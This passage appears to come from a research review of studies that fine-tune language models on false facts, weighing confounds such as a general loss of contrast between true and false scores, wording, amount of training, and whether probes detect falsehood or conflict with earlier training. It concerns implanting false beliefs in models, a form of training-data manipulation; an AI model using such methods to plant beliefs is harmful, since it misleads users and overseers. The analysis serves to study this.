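*What happens when you train models on false facts* found that implanting a claim also changed unrelated beliefs, mainly in the 3-billion-parameter model. In the 8-billion-parameter model, related beliefs shifted as expected in one experiment and only partly in two others.

The changes in unrelated beliefs might be the same effect as the smaller gap between true and false statements. If training moves every score towards the middle, an unrelated true belief will appear weaker and an unrelated false one will appear stronger. To measure how far an implanted claim spreads, researchers should compare related beliefs with unrelated ones that had similar scores before training. A related belief has changed because of its content only if its score moves further than theirs.

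Sutradhar and Roger found that training on a single false fact made models worse at telling real entities from fictional ones. A similar loss of contrast could explain this. They used the models' answers rather than a probe, so a problem with fitting probes can't account for both results. However, neither comparison includes models trained on true documents about the same subjects, so falsehood is only one possible cause.

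### Subject, wording, amount and truth value

No single comparison described here isolates the truth of the documents completely. The table shows what differed between the trained models in each comparison.

| Comparison | What differed | What stayed roughly the same |
|---|---|---|
| Churina and colleagues, different shares of false passages | Truth value | Questions, writing styles, amount of training |
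| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, wrong outputs | Whether the output fits the input | Inputs, number of examples |
| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, typing and grammar errors | Wording of the input | Outputs, number of examples |
| Minder and colleagues, added web text | Variety and amount of training | False documents |
| *What happens when you train models on false facts*, false documents against other text | Subject, format and truth value | Starting model |

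The models trained on different shares of false passages come closest to differing only in the truth of their training text. Each trained on the same 52 questions for roughly 11,300 to 11,800 updates. But Churina and colleagues compared each of these models with a clean one, so every score includes the effects of further training. Comparing the model trained on 10% false passages directly with the one trained on 100% would remove much of this shared effect. Repeating each run with several seeds would then show whether the remaining difference exceeds the ordinary variation between runs.

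The effect of wording is harder to assess. Typing and grammar errors changed CKA less than wrong outputs did, but the errors were only mild changes to the inputs. We can't infer from them how much activations would change if true and false documents differed in tone or vocabulary.

Slocum and colleagues implanted both true and false claims, so their harder probe separates a claim's truth from the general effects of training on synthetic documents. But the false claims it missed included those about events after the model's original training data ended, which contradict less of what the model had already learned. The probe may therefore detect conflict with earlier training rather than falsehood.
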